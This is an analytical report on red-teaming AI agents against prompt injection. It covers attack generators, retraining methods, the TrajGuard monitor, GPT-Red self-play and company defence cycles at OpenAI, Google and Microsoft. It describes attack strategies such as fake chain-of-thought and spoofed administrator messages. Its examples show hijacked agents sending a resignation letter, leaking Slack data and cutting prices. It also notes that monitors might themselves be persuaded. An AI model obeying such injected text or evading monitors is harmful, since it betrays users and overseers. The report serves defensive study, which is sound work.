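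The average attack success rate across the six combinations fell from about 89% to 42%. Training stopped almost all attacks that relied on random-looking strings, but was much less effective against attacks in ordinary language. TAP still succeeded nearly every time with the calendar tool.

Shi and colleagues write that without the adapted attacks they would have overestimated how robust the new model was. When they ran 1,799 prompts containing fixed attacks tuned on Gemini 2.0, the success rate fell from 92% to 18%. A company that reruns only its regression suite after retraining could also overestimate its model's robustness.

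The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training, because Gemini 2.5 differs from Gemini 2.0 in other ways. Shi and colleagues suspect that the newer model's greater capability partly offset the benefit of the training. If so, the training helped more than the table shows. Adding the reminder to Gemini 2.5 cut TAP's success rate with the calendar tool from 94.6% to 6.2%. Since the reminder alone had held TAP to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0, it probably provided most of the protection in this scenario. The reminder would be awkward in a real product, though, because users sometimes want an agent to share their private details, for instance to book a flight.

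### More successful attacks, weaker defence

A company that retrains a model has to decide which attacks to train it on. To test whether it works to use attacks from the red team that succeeds most often, He and colleagues compared two published attack generators, RL-Hammer and PISmith. Each is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write injections, with a reward whenever the agent carries out the attacker's task.

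He and colleagues ran both generators, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against Qwen3-4B, a small open model with four billion parameters, on 560 simulated tasks. Each task combined a user's request with an attacker's goal. PISmith succeeded at least once on 385 tasks (68.75%) and produced 7,132 successful attacks in total, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 187 (33.39%) and produced 4,282. PISmith was clearly the better red team by the standards of a penetration test.

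The researchers then retrained one copy of the agent on each collection and tested both on 40 tasks from AgentDojo, a separate set of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office work. Both copies faced three attacks that neither had seen in training. One used fixed texts that imitate the formatting of a chat. The other two were search programs that rewrote their injections for up to about 250 attempts per task. A task counted as broken if any attempt worked. The most successful attack on the copy trained on PISmith's attacks broke 47.5% of the tasks, compared with 27.5% for the copy trained on RL-Hammer's.

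He and colleagues repeated the comparison with a second model, Llama-8B, and a second way of retraining. In training by reward, the agent attempts each task itself and scores a point only if it finishes the user's task without carrying out the attacker's. In training by imitation, it learns to copy what the original agent did when there was no attack. The table also includes results for He and colleagues' own generator and the number of ordinary tasks, out of 97, that each agent completed when there was no attack.

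| Attacks used in training | Retraining method | Worst-case attack success, Qwen3-4B | Ordinary tasks completed, Qwen3-4B | Worst-case attack success, Llama-8B | Ordinary tasks completed, Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | – | 60 | – | 39 |
| RL-Hammer | Reward | 27.5% | 53 | 25.0% | 29 |
| PISmith | Reward | 47.5% | 59 | 27.5% | 25 |
| PIPETTE | Reward | 20.0% | 58 | 10.0% | 34 |
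| RL-Hammer | Imitation | 15.0% | 48 | 15.0% | 15 |
| PISmith | Imitation | 12.5% | 52 | 20.0% | 16 |
| PIPETTE | Imitation | 2.5% | 57 | 5.0% | 29 |

PISmith's larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups. Only one difference is large, with 19 of 40 tasks broken for PISmith and 11 for RL-Hammer. The others are one or two tasks. Even for the large difference, the Wilson intervals overlap (about 33% to 63% for PISmith and 16% to 43% for RL-Hammer). The experiment is therefore good evidence that collecting more successful attacks doesn't guarantee a better defence, but weak evidence that PISmith's attacks are generally worse for training.

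The 40 tasks are also unusually hard to defend, because He and colleagues chose tasks on which simple attacks had already succeeded against the original Qwen3-4B. The percentages are useful for comparing defences, but not for estimating how often an attack on an ordinary task would succeed.

### One trick in many wordings

He and colleagues think that the generators kept reusing a few strategies. Once a generator finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it can get its full reward by rewording the trick for other tasks. An agent trained on thousands of rewordings may learn to resist that trick but remain vulnerable to others.

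Both generators already had measures to prevent repetition, but these affected only the wording of an attack, not its strategy. RL-Hammer can earn extra rewards for texts that differ from one another, but its developers found that it sometimes earned them by changing capitalisation or adding irrelevant sentences. PISmith encourages random variation in the text, but does so less once attacks start to succeed.

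To test their explanation, He and colleagues needed a way to measure strategies separately from wording. They had a language model read each successful attack and explain, without details of the particular task, how it diverted the agent. They then converted each explanation into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and looked for a small set of basic strategies that could be combined to reproduce all the vectors. If *x* is the vector for one explanation and the columns of *D* are the basic strategies, the method finds the weights *γ* that minimise:

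½‖*x* − *Dγ*‖² + *λ*‖*γ*‖₁

The first term is small when the strategies reproduce the explanation well. The second grows with the size of the weights, so the method uses only a few strategies for each attack. One resulting strategy was to pretend the current task had ended and then give the agent new instructions. Another was to present the attacker's goal as a to-do list item, so that it looked like part of the agent's normal work.

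When a new attack arrives, another language model rates how completely the known strategies explain it, and the rating becomes an "explainability score" between 0 and 1. An attack that rewords a known strategy should score close to 1, and one that uses an entirely new strategy should score close to 0.

He and colleagues used the score to check how well each generator's growing collection covered the unseen attacks that imitate chat formatting. If a generator kept finding new strategies, its collection should have covered more of these attacks as training went on. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama-8B. PISmith's stopped rising, or fell slightly, after the first two of nine measurements. This supports the explanation, but the score depends on a language model's ratings, which the researchers haven't checked against human judgement. They also say they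 haven't shown that lack of variety is the only cause of the weaker defence.

### Rewarding new strategies

The generator in PIPETTE earns an extra reward for successful attacks that the known strategies can't explain:

novelty reward = success × (1 − explainability score)

Success is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it doesn't, so the generator gets no reward for nonsense that resembles no known strategy. The program updates its list of strategies every 25 training steps and keeps the old ones, so the generator can't get the reward again by reusing an earlier strategy.

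Suppose the generator makes six attempts at one task. Three succeed with a familiar trick, one succeeds with a new trick and two fail. Training that rewarded only success would treat the four successes equally. PIPETTE compares each type of reward with the average for the six attempts and gives novelty half the weight of success. If the familiar attacks score 1 for explainability and the new one scores 0, training reinforces the new trick nearly four times as strongly as each familiar attack.

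The new generator's collections explained the unseen chat-formatting attacks much better, with scores of about 0.60 on Qwen3-4B and 0.77 on Llama-8B. Agents trained on these collections had the lowest attack success rates in all four set-ups. Training by reward, for example, reduced the worst-case rate to 20.0% on Qwen3-4B and 10.0% on Llama-8B.

This result doesn't separate the effect of the attacks' variety from that of their number, because PIPETTE's generator also found the most attacks. It broke 70.54% of the training tasks on Qwen3-4B and collected 8,299 successful attacks, more than PISmith. It also trained on 12 tasks per step, while the other two generators trained on four. Over 250 steps, it would have trained on each of the 560 tasks about five times on average, compared with about twice for the other two. Some of the improvement may come from this broader practice. A cleaner test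 would train agents on equal-sized collections of attacks from the same tasks, varying only the number of strategies.

The practical lesson for a company is more about the mix of attacks than the particular algorithm. If a red team has 50 successful hostile invoices and 45 of them claim that a supplier has changed banks, the collection is less useful for training than 50 varied attacks would be. Sorting the attacks by how they mislead the agent would reveal this repetition and help the company choose which attacks to keep in its regression suite.

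### The cost to ordinary work

Retraining can make an agent worse at its job. In He and colleagues' experiment, Llama-8B declined the most. It completed 39 of the 97 ordinary tasks before retraining but only 15 after learning by imitation from RL-Hammer's attacks. A company would be unlikely to accept that loss, however well the agent resisted attacks.

Such losses also make attack success rates harder to interpret. An agent that often gives up will also carry out fewer of the attacker's tasks, so part of its apparent security may be incompetence. *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (Zhu and Yang, 2026) reports this pattern in a comparison of model sizes. Attacks on a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters succeeded 0.1% of the time, but that model completed only 10.2% of ordinary tasks. The four-billion-parameter version completed 30.8%, and attacks on it succeeded 41.8% of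 the time.

He and colleagues suggest different causes for the losses under the two retraining methods. An agent that learns by imitation gets no feedback when it strays from the recorded example, and may start to refuse harmless text that contains an order. An agent that learns by reward gets a single score for the whole task. It scores 0 both when it obeys the attacker and when it ignores the attacker but stops halfway through the user's request, so it can't work out from the score what it did wrong.

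PIPETTE's own retraining method tries to fix both problems. It first trains the agent to check, before each action, whether the latest tool result contains instructions and whether every planned tool call serves the user's request. In the invoice example, the agent may take an amount from the invoice, but it may not change a supplier's bank account just because of an instruction there.

The method then gives feedback on each token, which is a word or part of a word that the model produces. During training, the developers know exactly which text is hostile. They take what the agent wrote and compute how likely each token would have been if they had told the agent to ignore the hostile text, and how likely if they had told it to obey. The feedback is based on:

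log(probability if told to ignore / probability if told to obey)

Suppose a token has a probability of 0.6 when the agent is told to ignore the attack and 0.1 when it is told to obey. The ratio is 6, and its logarithm is about 1.8, so training encourages that token. A token that is more likely when the agent is told to obey gets a negative value. Training can therefore encourage the steps where the agent read the invoice correctly and discourage only those where it started to change the bank account.

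With this method, Qwen3-4B completed 63 of the 97 ordinary tasks, three more than before retraining, and Llama-8B completed 40, one more than before. These differences are too small to show an improvement, but there is no sign of the earlier losses. On the larger Qwen3.6-27B, completion fell from 93.81% to 92.78%.

He and colleagues also added the parts of the method one by one on Qwen3-4B. Before retraining, the attacks that imitate chat formatting succeeded 46.19% of the time. Training by reward on the varied attacks cut this to 3.57%, adding the two checks cut it to 2.38%, and adding the feedback on tokens cut it to 1.43%. Most of the resistance therefore came from ordinary retraining on the new collection. The additions did more for usefulness, raising the share of users' tasks that the agent completed under attack from 45.48% to 58.10%.

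The search programs test the full method harder. The stronger of the two broke 28 of the 40 AgentDojo tasks on Qwen3.6-27B before retraining and two afterwards. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model already trained to prioritise trusted instructions, the number fell from 37 to four. The programs learned from their failures but had no description of how the defence worked. They also used a small attacking model and stopped after about 250 attempts, and He and colleagues acknowledge that attacks with a larger budget might break more tasks.

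He and colleagues ran only one round of attack and retraining, and did not train a new generator against the hardened agent. A single round can't uncover weaknesses that the retraining introduces. The team in the invoice example found that kind of weakness by showing the red team the new rule and letting them try again.

### Scoring attacks by how far they get

PIPETTE learns only from attacks that succeed. Zhu and Yang argue that a failed attack is also informative if it moves the agent part of the way towards the attacker's goal. Their system, TrajRed, starts with an ordered list of the tool calls the attacker needs. If the agent makes the first *M* of the *K* calls on the list, the progress score is *M*/*K*, even if the agent makes other calls in between.

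In one example, a user asks an agent to find the Slack channel with the fewest messages and add a colleague to it. The attacker wants the agent to copy the messages from every channel and post them on an outside website, which takes six calls. With a simple injection, the agent made five of the calls, for a score of 0.833, but never posted the messages. TrajRed rewrote the injection as a detailed plan, and the agent made all six calls.

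The example also exposes a weakness in the score. An honest agent would have to list the channels and read their messages to find the one with the fewest, so the first five calls may only be the agent doing its job. Zhu and Yang's data supports this: progress scores tend to be somewhat higher when the user's task and the attack need the same tools, but attacks don't tend to succeed more often. A detection built on the early steps would probably raise many false alarms. The post to an outside website is what reveals the attack, as the change of bank account did in the invoice attack.

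TrajRed uses the scores to train its attack generator. For each task, the generator rewrites one of six standard injections several times, and training favours the versions that get the agent further. Comparisons between two versions count for more when the difference between them is bigger. Zhu and Yang trained on 559 AgentDojo task pairs and tested on another 141, with Qwen3-4B as the agent.

TrajRed's attacks succeeded 41.8% of the time, compared with 34.9% for AdvAgent, the strongest rival generator, and 21.3% for the best of the standard injections. These figures are unweighted averages over four types of work, so the 14 travel cases count as much as the 82 office cases. Counting every case equally lowers the rates to about 29% for TrajRed and 25% for AdvAgent and narrows TrajRed's lead.

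Zhu and Yang also trained a generator only on whether attacks succeeded or failed. It reached 37.0%, so scoring progress added about five percentage points. Without the extra weight for bigger differences, though, the progress-trained generator did worse than the one trained on success or failure, so partial progress appears to be a useful but noisy signal.

### A monitor built from recorded attacks

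Zhu and Yang also used the attacks to build a defence that leaves the model unchanged. They stored patterns from TrajRed's most dangerous runs on the training tasks in a memory for TrajGuard, a language model that monitors the agent. TrajGuard reads each tool result before the agent uses it and each planned tool call before the agent makes it, and gives each a risk score from 0 to 1. It ends the run if the score is 0.75 or more, and makes a record but lets the run continue if the score is between 0.35 and 0.75.

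This is closer than retraining to the work of a purple team, because red-team findings feed a system that watches the agent and keeps records. It also stops attacks effectively in the tests:

| Defence | TrajRed's attacks | AdvAgent's attacks | RL-Hammer's attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8% | 34.9% | 16.6% | 54.0% |
| Repeating the user's request | 31.9% | 27.1% | 12.6% | 42.8% |
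| Classifier for injections | 6.4% | 9.0% | 5.2% | 27.8% |
| TrajGuard | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 52.7% |

The monitor stopped attacks from AdvAgent and RL-Hammer even though its memory contained only attacks from TrajRed. No attack succeeded on 141 task pairs, which by the rule of three is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2%, provided future attacks resemble the ones in the test.

That condition matters because TrajRed learned to attack an agent with no monitor, so its attacks were not built to beat one. Zhu and Yang leave the study of attackers who know about the monitor to future research. The monitor is itself a language model that reads hostile text, so an attacker might write an injection that persuades both it and the agent. The Gemini results are a reason to expect the monitor to protect less well once attackers can adapt, but this experiment doesn't measure how much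 less.

It is also unclear how much the monitor's memory of red-team attacks contributes to how well it works. Zhu and Yang tested each of the monitor's two checks alone. Reading tool results brought TrajRed's success rate to 0.0%, and checking planned actions left it at 1.4%. But they don't report results for a monitor with an empty memory. A capable language model might recognise most of these injections without examples, since many openly tell the agent to abandon its task.

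Zhu and Yang also don't report the false-alarm rate. Completion of ordinary tasks fell from 54.0% to 52.7%. If the monitor stopped harmless runs at random, it would have had to stop about 2.4% of them to cause this fall, because nearly half would have failed anyway. At that rate, a company with 100,000 harmless sessions a day would have about 2,400 of them interrupted, in addition to any that received only a warning. This is a rough estimate from a small difference. The baseline is also uncertain, since Zhu and Yang give 30.8% as the completion rate for Qwen3-4B in their comparison of model sizes and don't explain the discrepancy.

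### Simulated work and missing defenders

All three experiments used simulated tools and invented data. AgentDojo's bank has no accounts department, fraud team or person who approves payments, and its tasks take only minutes. The attacker usually has one place to hide text and one goal. In a real portfolio, an injection could sit in a shared document store for weeks or pass from one agent to another. Zhu and Yang list long-running work, persistent memory and groups of agents as subjects for later research.

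Most of the detailed comparisons used small agents, with four or eight billion parameters, and the largest open model had 27 billion. Larger models could be easier or harder to attack. Zhu and Yang found that attacks on Qwen3-14B succeeded less than half as often as on Qwen3-4B, but Shi and colleagues found no steady improvement in robustness as Gemini became more capable, and models better at following instructions were sometimes easier to attack. Shi and colleagues tested models from Google's main product line, but without the extra protections that Google's products add.

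A larger gap for monitoring is that the experiments measure little about alerts. A retrained agent may ignore a hostile invoice without alerting anyone. In one example from Shi and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 recognises an attack and warns the user, but the warning appears in the user's chat window, not in a security team's alert queue. PIPETTE's agents check each tool result for instructions, and a company could perhaps send the outcome to its monitoring system. However, He and colleagues didn't measure how often that check is right, and an attacker who has fooled the agent may also have fooled the check.

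Some of the defences include classifiers, but the experiments usually report detection and prevention as a single number. Shi and colleagues count an attack as successful if the agent obeys it and the classifier misses it, so a low success rate can mean that the agent resisted the attacks, that the classifier caught them, or some of each. Experiments by He and colleagues show that the response to an alert also matters. With PromptGuard, a classifier for injections, only 0.24% of the chat-formatting attacks on Qwen3-4B succeeded. But the system discarded every tool result that PromptGuard flagged, including the harmless data in it, and the agent finished only 16.19% of users' tasks under attack.

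Shi and colleagues report mostly discouraging detection results. A filter for improbable text, set to raise false alarms on 1% of harmless material, missed the best fixed attack more than 90% of the time. On Gemma-2-9B, a smaller Google model, a detector that monitored the model's internal attention caught 87% of one program's attacks and 69% of another's, with a false-alarm rate of up to 10%. A separate classifier did better, with high detection rates and no false alarms on the harmless emails they tested.

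No person investigates an alert in any of these experiments, so they can't show whether an analyst would have believed TrajGuard's warning, how long the analyst would have taken to act, or whether attackers and defenders find more gaps by working side by side than by exchanging written reports. TrajGuard does give reasons when it blocks a run, for example that a message told the agent to send private data to an outside address. An analyst could use that to look for other agents that had read the same message, but Zhu and Yang leave open when the system should pass a case to a person.

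## What AI companies report about their own attack-and-fix cycles

The researchers in those experiments built each defence once and tested it on simulated work. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft describe repeatedly attacking and repairing their own products, and they explain how a successful attack can lead to a retrained model, a new rule or a better classifier. But each company designed its own tests and chose which results to publish, and nearly all the published figures measure whether attacks succeed rather than whether anyone detects them.

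### Rehearsing attacks on a browser agent

ChatGPT Atlas is OpenAI's web browser. In its agent mode, a language model reads web pages and clicks and types on the user's behalf. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a cycle for finding injections that work on this agent and repairing the weaknesses:

1. A language model that OpenAI trained as an attacker writes an injection, such as a hostile email.
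2. A simulator works out how the browser agent would react, and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
3. The attacking model uses the record to revise the injection, and repeats the test several times before settling on a final version.
4. Reinforcement learning rewards attacks that work, so the attacking model improves.
5. OpenAI retrains the browser agent, giving priority to attacks that the agent currently fails to resist.
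6. OpenAI uses the records of successful attacks to improve its monitoring, the safety instructions in the agent's prompt and other safeguards.

In OpenAI's example, the attacking model placed a hostile email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead. OpenAI says some attacks take tens or hundreds of steps, and some strategies had not appeared in its human red-teaming or in outside reports. After the attacking model found a new class of injections, OpenAI retrained the agent and released the new version to all Atlas users. The company can also imitate techniques it sees real attackers using and feed them into the same cycle.

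OpenAI says little about the sixth step, which would interest a purple team most. For example, a rule could raise an alert whenever the agent emails someone the user didn't mention, which would catch the resignation letter however the attacker worded the injection. OpenAI doesn't say whether it wrote such a rule, and it gives no other example of a detection that came from an attack record.

The post also includes no attack success rates from before and after the update, so a reader can't tell how much safer the update made Atlas. It is still good evidence that the cycle exists and has led to at least one release. OpenAI expects that prompt injection will probably never be fully "solved".

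### Training the attacker and the defender together

In July 2026, OpenAI published a more detailed account, this time with figures, of a stronger attacking model, GPT-Red. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method called self-play, in which the attacking model and the models it attacks learn at the same time.

In each round, the training program picks a task, a defending model and a place where an outsider could plausibly put text, such as an email, a local file or part of a web page. It also gives GPT-Red a goal, such as stealing simulated private data. GPT-Red tries attacks on the defender, sees how it responds and submits a final attack. If that attack breaks the rules, for example by changing something a real attacker couldn't reach, GPT-Red gets no reward. Otherwise, GPT-Red gets a reward if the attack succeeds, and the defender gets one if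 it resists the attack and finishes the user's task. Once the defenders learn to resist a strategy, GPT-Red has to find another.

In early trials with a single defender, the attacking model often settled on a narrow class of attacks. PIPETTE counters this by rewarding new strategies, while Wallace and colleagues trained the attacker against many defenders with different weaknesses. In one test with nine defenders, attacks that worked on one didn't always work on the others, which suggests the attacker had learned to tailor its attacks to each defender.

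Training GPT-Red used about as much computing power as the reinforcement-learning stage of OpenAI's recent production models. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks in training GPT-5.6 Sol, and had already used attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red to train several previous models.

A smaller experiment gives some evidence that self-play itself helps. Wallace and colleagues trained copies of a small GPT-5-series model against three attackers: an ordinary language model, the same kind of model with the ability to test its attacks on the defender, and an attacker trained by self-play. The copy trained against the self-play attacker improved fastest and ended up most resistant. This comparison is fairer than one between two product generations, but it covers only direct prompt injections, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions, and not indirect ones like the hostile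 invoice.

### What the 84% and the 13% compare

OpenAI's summary *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios from a public red-teaming competition, while human testers succeeded in 13%. OpenAI ran GPT-Red on its own copy of the competition, and the scenarios differed from those used to train GPT-Red.

Part of this gap comes from practising on the target. Wallace and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker. It did about as well as the human testers when it wrote a single attack without trying it out. It did much better when it could test its attacks on the defender and revise them, though still not as well as GPT-Red. The comparison therefore shows what a well-equipped automated attacker can do, but not how a person and GPT-Red would compare with equal time and access. Wallace and colleagues add that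 humans may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not.

GPT-Red also attacked a real AI agent called Vendy, built by Andon Labs, which runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. Vendy takes orders, sets prices and talks to customers on Slack. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the live agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. GPT-Red's message contained false details that made it seem to come from a trusted administrator. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses and says new safeguards are being tested.

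This test shows that nothing stopped the attack, but not whether anyone noticed it. A rule comparing each new price with what the machine's owner had paid for the item would probably have caught two of the three actions. A purple-team report would have recorded whether such a rule existed and whether it fired.

### How resistant is GPT-5.6?

In "fake chain-of-thought" attacks, hostile text imitates the model's own reasoning so that the model mistakes the attacker's instructions for its own earlier conclusions. OpenAI says these attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol. The paper gives more exact figures from its test of direct injections, in which GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of the attacks and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%.

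The result for GPT-5.6 depends heavily on how closely a test resembles the training:

| Test | Relation to GPT-5.6's training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections | Same attacking model | 0.05% succeeded |
| Fake chain-of-thought attacks, direct | Same attacking model, one class of attack | 4.1% succeeded |
| Indirect injections that people wrote for the competition | Outside attackers, but the attacks are older than GPT-5.6 | None succeeded |
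| New indirect injections by GPT-Red in the competition's scenarios | Same attacking model in new scenarios, able to adapt to GPT-5.6 | Under 4% succeeded |
| Stronger indirect injections and unseen types of task | Attacks and tasks kept out of training | Between 11% and almost 50% succeeded |

For the last row, Wallace and colleagues ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out of training one set of tasks from each type of work, and all the tasks in which an agent writes software. A model that had only memorised the training attacks would do badly on this test. Some of the apparent failures may come from scoring errors or ambiguous tasks, which Wallace and colleagues say can keep any model from a perfect score.

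Even at a success rate of 4%, an attacker who makes 20 independent attempts has a 56% chance of succeeding at least once. But unlike most attackers, GPT-Red usually saw the user's latest message and could practise on the model. The test also left out the safeguards OpenAI puts around the model, so Wallace and colleagues expect real attackers to succeed less often.

The perfect score on human attacks is less impressive than it looks because those attacks were a fixed set, which can overstate a model's robustness, as it did with Gemini. GPT-Red's new attacks are a better test, but GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5 and against the defenders in self-play. An attacker trained specifically against GPT-5.6 might find weaknesses that GPT-Red missed.

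GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 differ in more than their training against attacks, as do Gemini 2.0 and 2.5. OpenAI says that this training didn't affect the model's normal capabilities or make it refuse more legitimate requests, but its summary gives no figures for either claim.

### From a reported attack to a classifier

*Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) gives the fullest public account of how a company turns red-team findings into detections. Google Workspace is Google's office software, which includes Gmail and Docs. Its Gemini assistant reads users' emails and files, so anyone who can email a user can try a prompt injection.

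Google finds new attacks through four sources. Its human red team imitates users and attackers, and automated programs generate and revise attacks in large numbers. Outside researchers report weaknesses for rewards, and some attend live events where Google lets them attack features before release. Staff also watch social media, blogs and press reports for published attacks.

Google's security staff reproduce each new attack, check that it isn't a duplicate, classify it by technique and effect, and assign it to the people responsible for fixing it. The attack then goes into a central catalogue. Reproducing an attack matters when many reports come from outside, because an attack that worked on another company's assistant may not work on Gemini.

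A system called Simula then generates variants of each catalogued attack. Google divides the variants into a training set and a validation set, and uses them to improve four kinds of defence:

| Defence | Example | How Google updates it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Asking the user to confirm an action, or limiting which tools the assistant may use one after another | By changing settings, including text patterns that block a known attack |
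| Classifiers | A model that looks for hostile instructions in an email | By retraining on the new variants |
| Defences that use a language model | A model with security instructions in its prompt | By rewriting the instructions and measuring whether they work better |
| Gemini itself | Ignoring an instruction hidden in a file | By retraining on variants and recent attacks |

Fixed rules are the quickest to change, so Google uses them for urgent repairs. A rule that blocks a text pattern belongs near the bottom of Bianco's pyramid, but it can still help during the days or weeks it takes to retrain a classifier. Adding a rule first and retraining the classifier later makes sense for other companies too, as long as somebody replaces the temporary rule.

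The classifiers are the clearest case of red-team findings being turned into detections. Google built them using its catalogue of attacks, according to *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025). If a classifier finds hostile instructions in part of the material the assistant has retrieved, the system removes that part and answers from the rest. If all of the material is hostile, the system blocks the answer. The user then sees a notice that Google has dealt with a security problem. Neither post describes an alert to a security team at the user's company, so that team might not learn of an attack even when the user has been notified.

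### Google's before-and-after test

To measure how much a change such as a retrained classifier or a rewritten prompt improves its defences, Google simulates the new attacks against several Workspace applications, including Gmail and Docs. It runs the whole test once with the defence on and once with it off, using the same standard set of test materials each time, and compares the results.

This isolates the effect of a repair better than comparing two generations of a model does, because everything else can stay the same. It also tests the whole system, so it can show that a classifier works well alone but adds little to the other defences. A company with its own agents could use the method without Google's resources. For the invoice agent, the company could run the same 20 hostile invoices several times with a new rule and several times without it.

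How much the test proves depends on how Google divides the variants between training and validation. Suppose the catalogue has 100 attacks and Simula generates 50 variants of each. If Google put a random four-fifths of the 5,000 variants in the training set, nearly every attack in the validation set would also have variants in the training set. A classifier could then score well by recognising familiar attacks in new wording. To measure how well it handles new attacks, Google would have to keep all the variants of some attacks out of training. Gavish says the validation examples are separate from the training examples, but doesn't say how Google separates them. Wallace and colleagues' test is stricter on this point because they held out whole sets of tasks.

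Measuring only the final success rate can also hide a classifier's value for detecting attempted attacks. Suppose a test contains 1,000 attacks and Gemini alone would obey 100 of them. A classifier flags 80% of all attacks, including 80 of the 100 that Gemini would obey, so it reduces successful attacks from 100 to 20. Google then retrains Gemini, which now obeys only 10 attacks, and the classifier reduces these to two. The classifier now prevents eight successful attacks instead of 80, although it still flags 800 attempts. If Google judged it only by its effect on attack success, Google might remove the classifier and lose the record of those attempts.

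Gavish reports that hardening has reduced the success rate of attacks without making Gemini less efficient at routine work, but he publishes no test results or figures to support this. The only percentage he gives is a 75% increase in synthetic data generation, which measures how many variants Google can produce rather than how well the defences work. According to the 2025 post, Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, but that figure is for Gmail's ordinary filters, not the injection classifiers.

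### Handing findings to the people who repair them

Microsoft has reported on a wider range of products. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than 80 red-team operations that Microsoft carried out between 2021 and October 2024. Most of its lessons concern how to attack AI systems, but several are relevant to fixing them.

Microsoft's AI red team only identifies risks, and the product teams develop the repairs. This frees the red team to move on to the next product, but each finding has to give the product team enough detail to reproduce the attack and understand its consequences. Bullwinkel and colleagues record the system, the kind of attacker, the techniques, the weakness and the effect. Their scheme also allows for several repairs to one weakness, but it has no entry for whether Microsoft's monitoring recorded the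 attack or raised an alert, which a purple-team exercise would be expected to report.

One video-processing application used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common program for handling video. An attacker could upload a crafted file to make the service contact internal systems that outsiders should not reach. Testing the language model alone would have missed this problem. The product team updated FFmpeg to remove the known flaw and moved it to an isolated environment without network access, which should limit the damage from future flaws.

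Another operation combined several weaknesses. The red team got a system to reveal the names of its internal functions and then write a script that called them, and used the script to extract private data. Each step might have left a record, so detecting any of the three could have exposed the attack. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't report which steps, if any, the defenders could see.

The review also recommends "break-fix cycles", or several rounds of attack and repair, which Microsoft used on its Phi-3 language models. Since a repair can introduce new risks, Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that continuous purple-teaming may raise the cost of attacks more than a single round of red-teaming. They are experienced practitioners, but they give no measurements to support this recommendation. They also don't report how many findings the product teams repaired, how long the repairs took or how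 many attacks still worked afterwards.

Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple, hand-written attacks often worked as well as attacks that required heavy computation, and sometimes better. Real attackers tend to prefer simple attacks because they need few resources. A company that tests its defences only with a model like GPT-Red could therefore miss simpler attacks through the software around the model.

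### Red, blue and green agents

Since May 2026, Google and Microsoft have sold systems that use AI agents for parts of the purple-team cycle. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Launches Flurry of AI Security Initiatives to Combat AI-Enabled Threats* (2026) compares Microsoft's Project Perception, announced in July, with Google's AI Threat Defense, which uses agents from the security company Wiz. In both, red agents look for ways to attack a company, blue agents investigate, and green agents make repairs.

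According to Clubic's *Microsoft dévoile Perception, son armée d’agents IA* (2026), Microsoft's red agents pass their findings to blue agents, which can write detection rules for the attack. The rules are meant to catch attempts to exploit a weakness before it is fixed. In November, Microsoft (2026) renamed the product Microsoft Perception and made it generally available, including an agent for writing detections. Business Standard's *Microsoft Perception joins AI cybersecurity push by OpenAI, Anthropic, more* (2026) adds that security staff must approve high-impact actions.

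The main argument for automation is speed. Microsoft says that a phishing campaign took about 14 days a year earlier, while comparable activity more recently took 85 minutes and grew from 10 targeted users to 3,000. Two teams that meet every quarter can't write a rule during such an attack. An agent might be able to, but there would be no time to test the rule on held-out variants or harmless activity.

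Gallot (2026), in *Rethinking security for the age of AI*, calls the three kinds of agent a "closed-loop system" that continuously improves a company's security. Her measured result is a score of 96% on CyberGym, a benchmark for software vulnerabilities, 12 points ahead of Anthropic's Mythos model. The score covers only the component that finds flaws in software. It doesn't measure whether the blue agents' rules catch attacks or whether a company that uses all three kinds of agent suffers fewer attacks.

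Microsoft also says that its triage agent can handle about 80% of the alerts in a typical queue, which means that it reaches a verdict on them, whether or not the verdict is correct. For example, if a company has 1,000 alerts, 10 of them from real attacks, the agent might give a verdict on 800, including eight of the real ones. If it marks two of those eight as harmless, the company may overlook a fifth of the real attacks, but the figure is still 80%. To judge the agent, a customer would need to know how often it dismisses a real attack, and could find out by running purple-team exercises and checking the agent's verdicts on the alerts they trigger.

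In October, Microsoft extended Project Perception to monitor a company's own AI agents. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Microsoft expands Project Perception to police AI agents* that the system looks for agents across the company, gives them identities and permissions, and estimates the risk of what each one is trying to do. "Guardian" agents supervise them together with the blue and green agents, and intervene when the risk rises. The system keeps a record so that staff can later work out why a risk arose.

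Lagonsin's article contains no detection rates and doesn't describe red agents testing this supervision with hostile emails or documents. The red agents in Business Standard's account look for weaknesses in a company's systems and web applications. A customer therefore can't assume that the vendor has tested the product's monitoring against attacks like the hostile invoice, and would have to run that exercise itself.

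### Can a company mark its own work?

Each of these companies chose its own attacker, test and measure. OpenAI's summary reports a 0.05% failure rate on one test, a sixth as many failures as an earlier model on another, and accuracy above 97% on others. Even if these figures are all correct, they can give too favourable an impression, because readers don't know which results OpenAI left out. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), which studied six red-teaming exercises, mostly by companies, noted that industry teams don't disclose all their methods. Readers also can't tell whether Gemini or GPT-5.6 resists injections better, because the companies used different tests.

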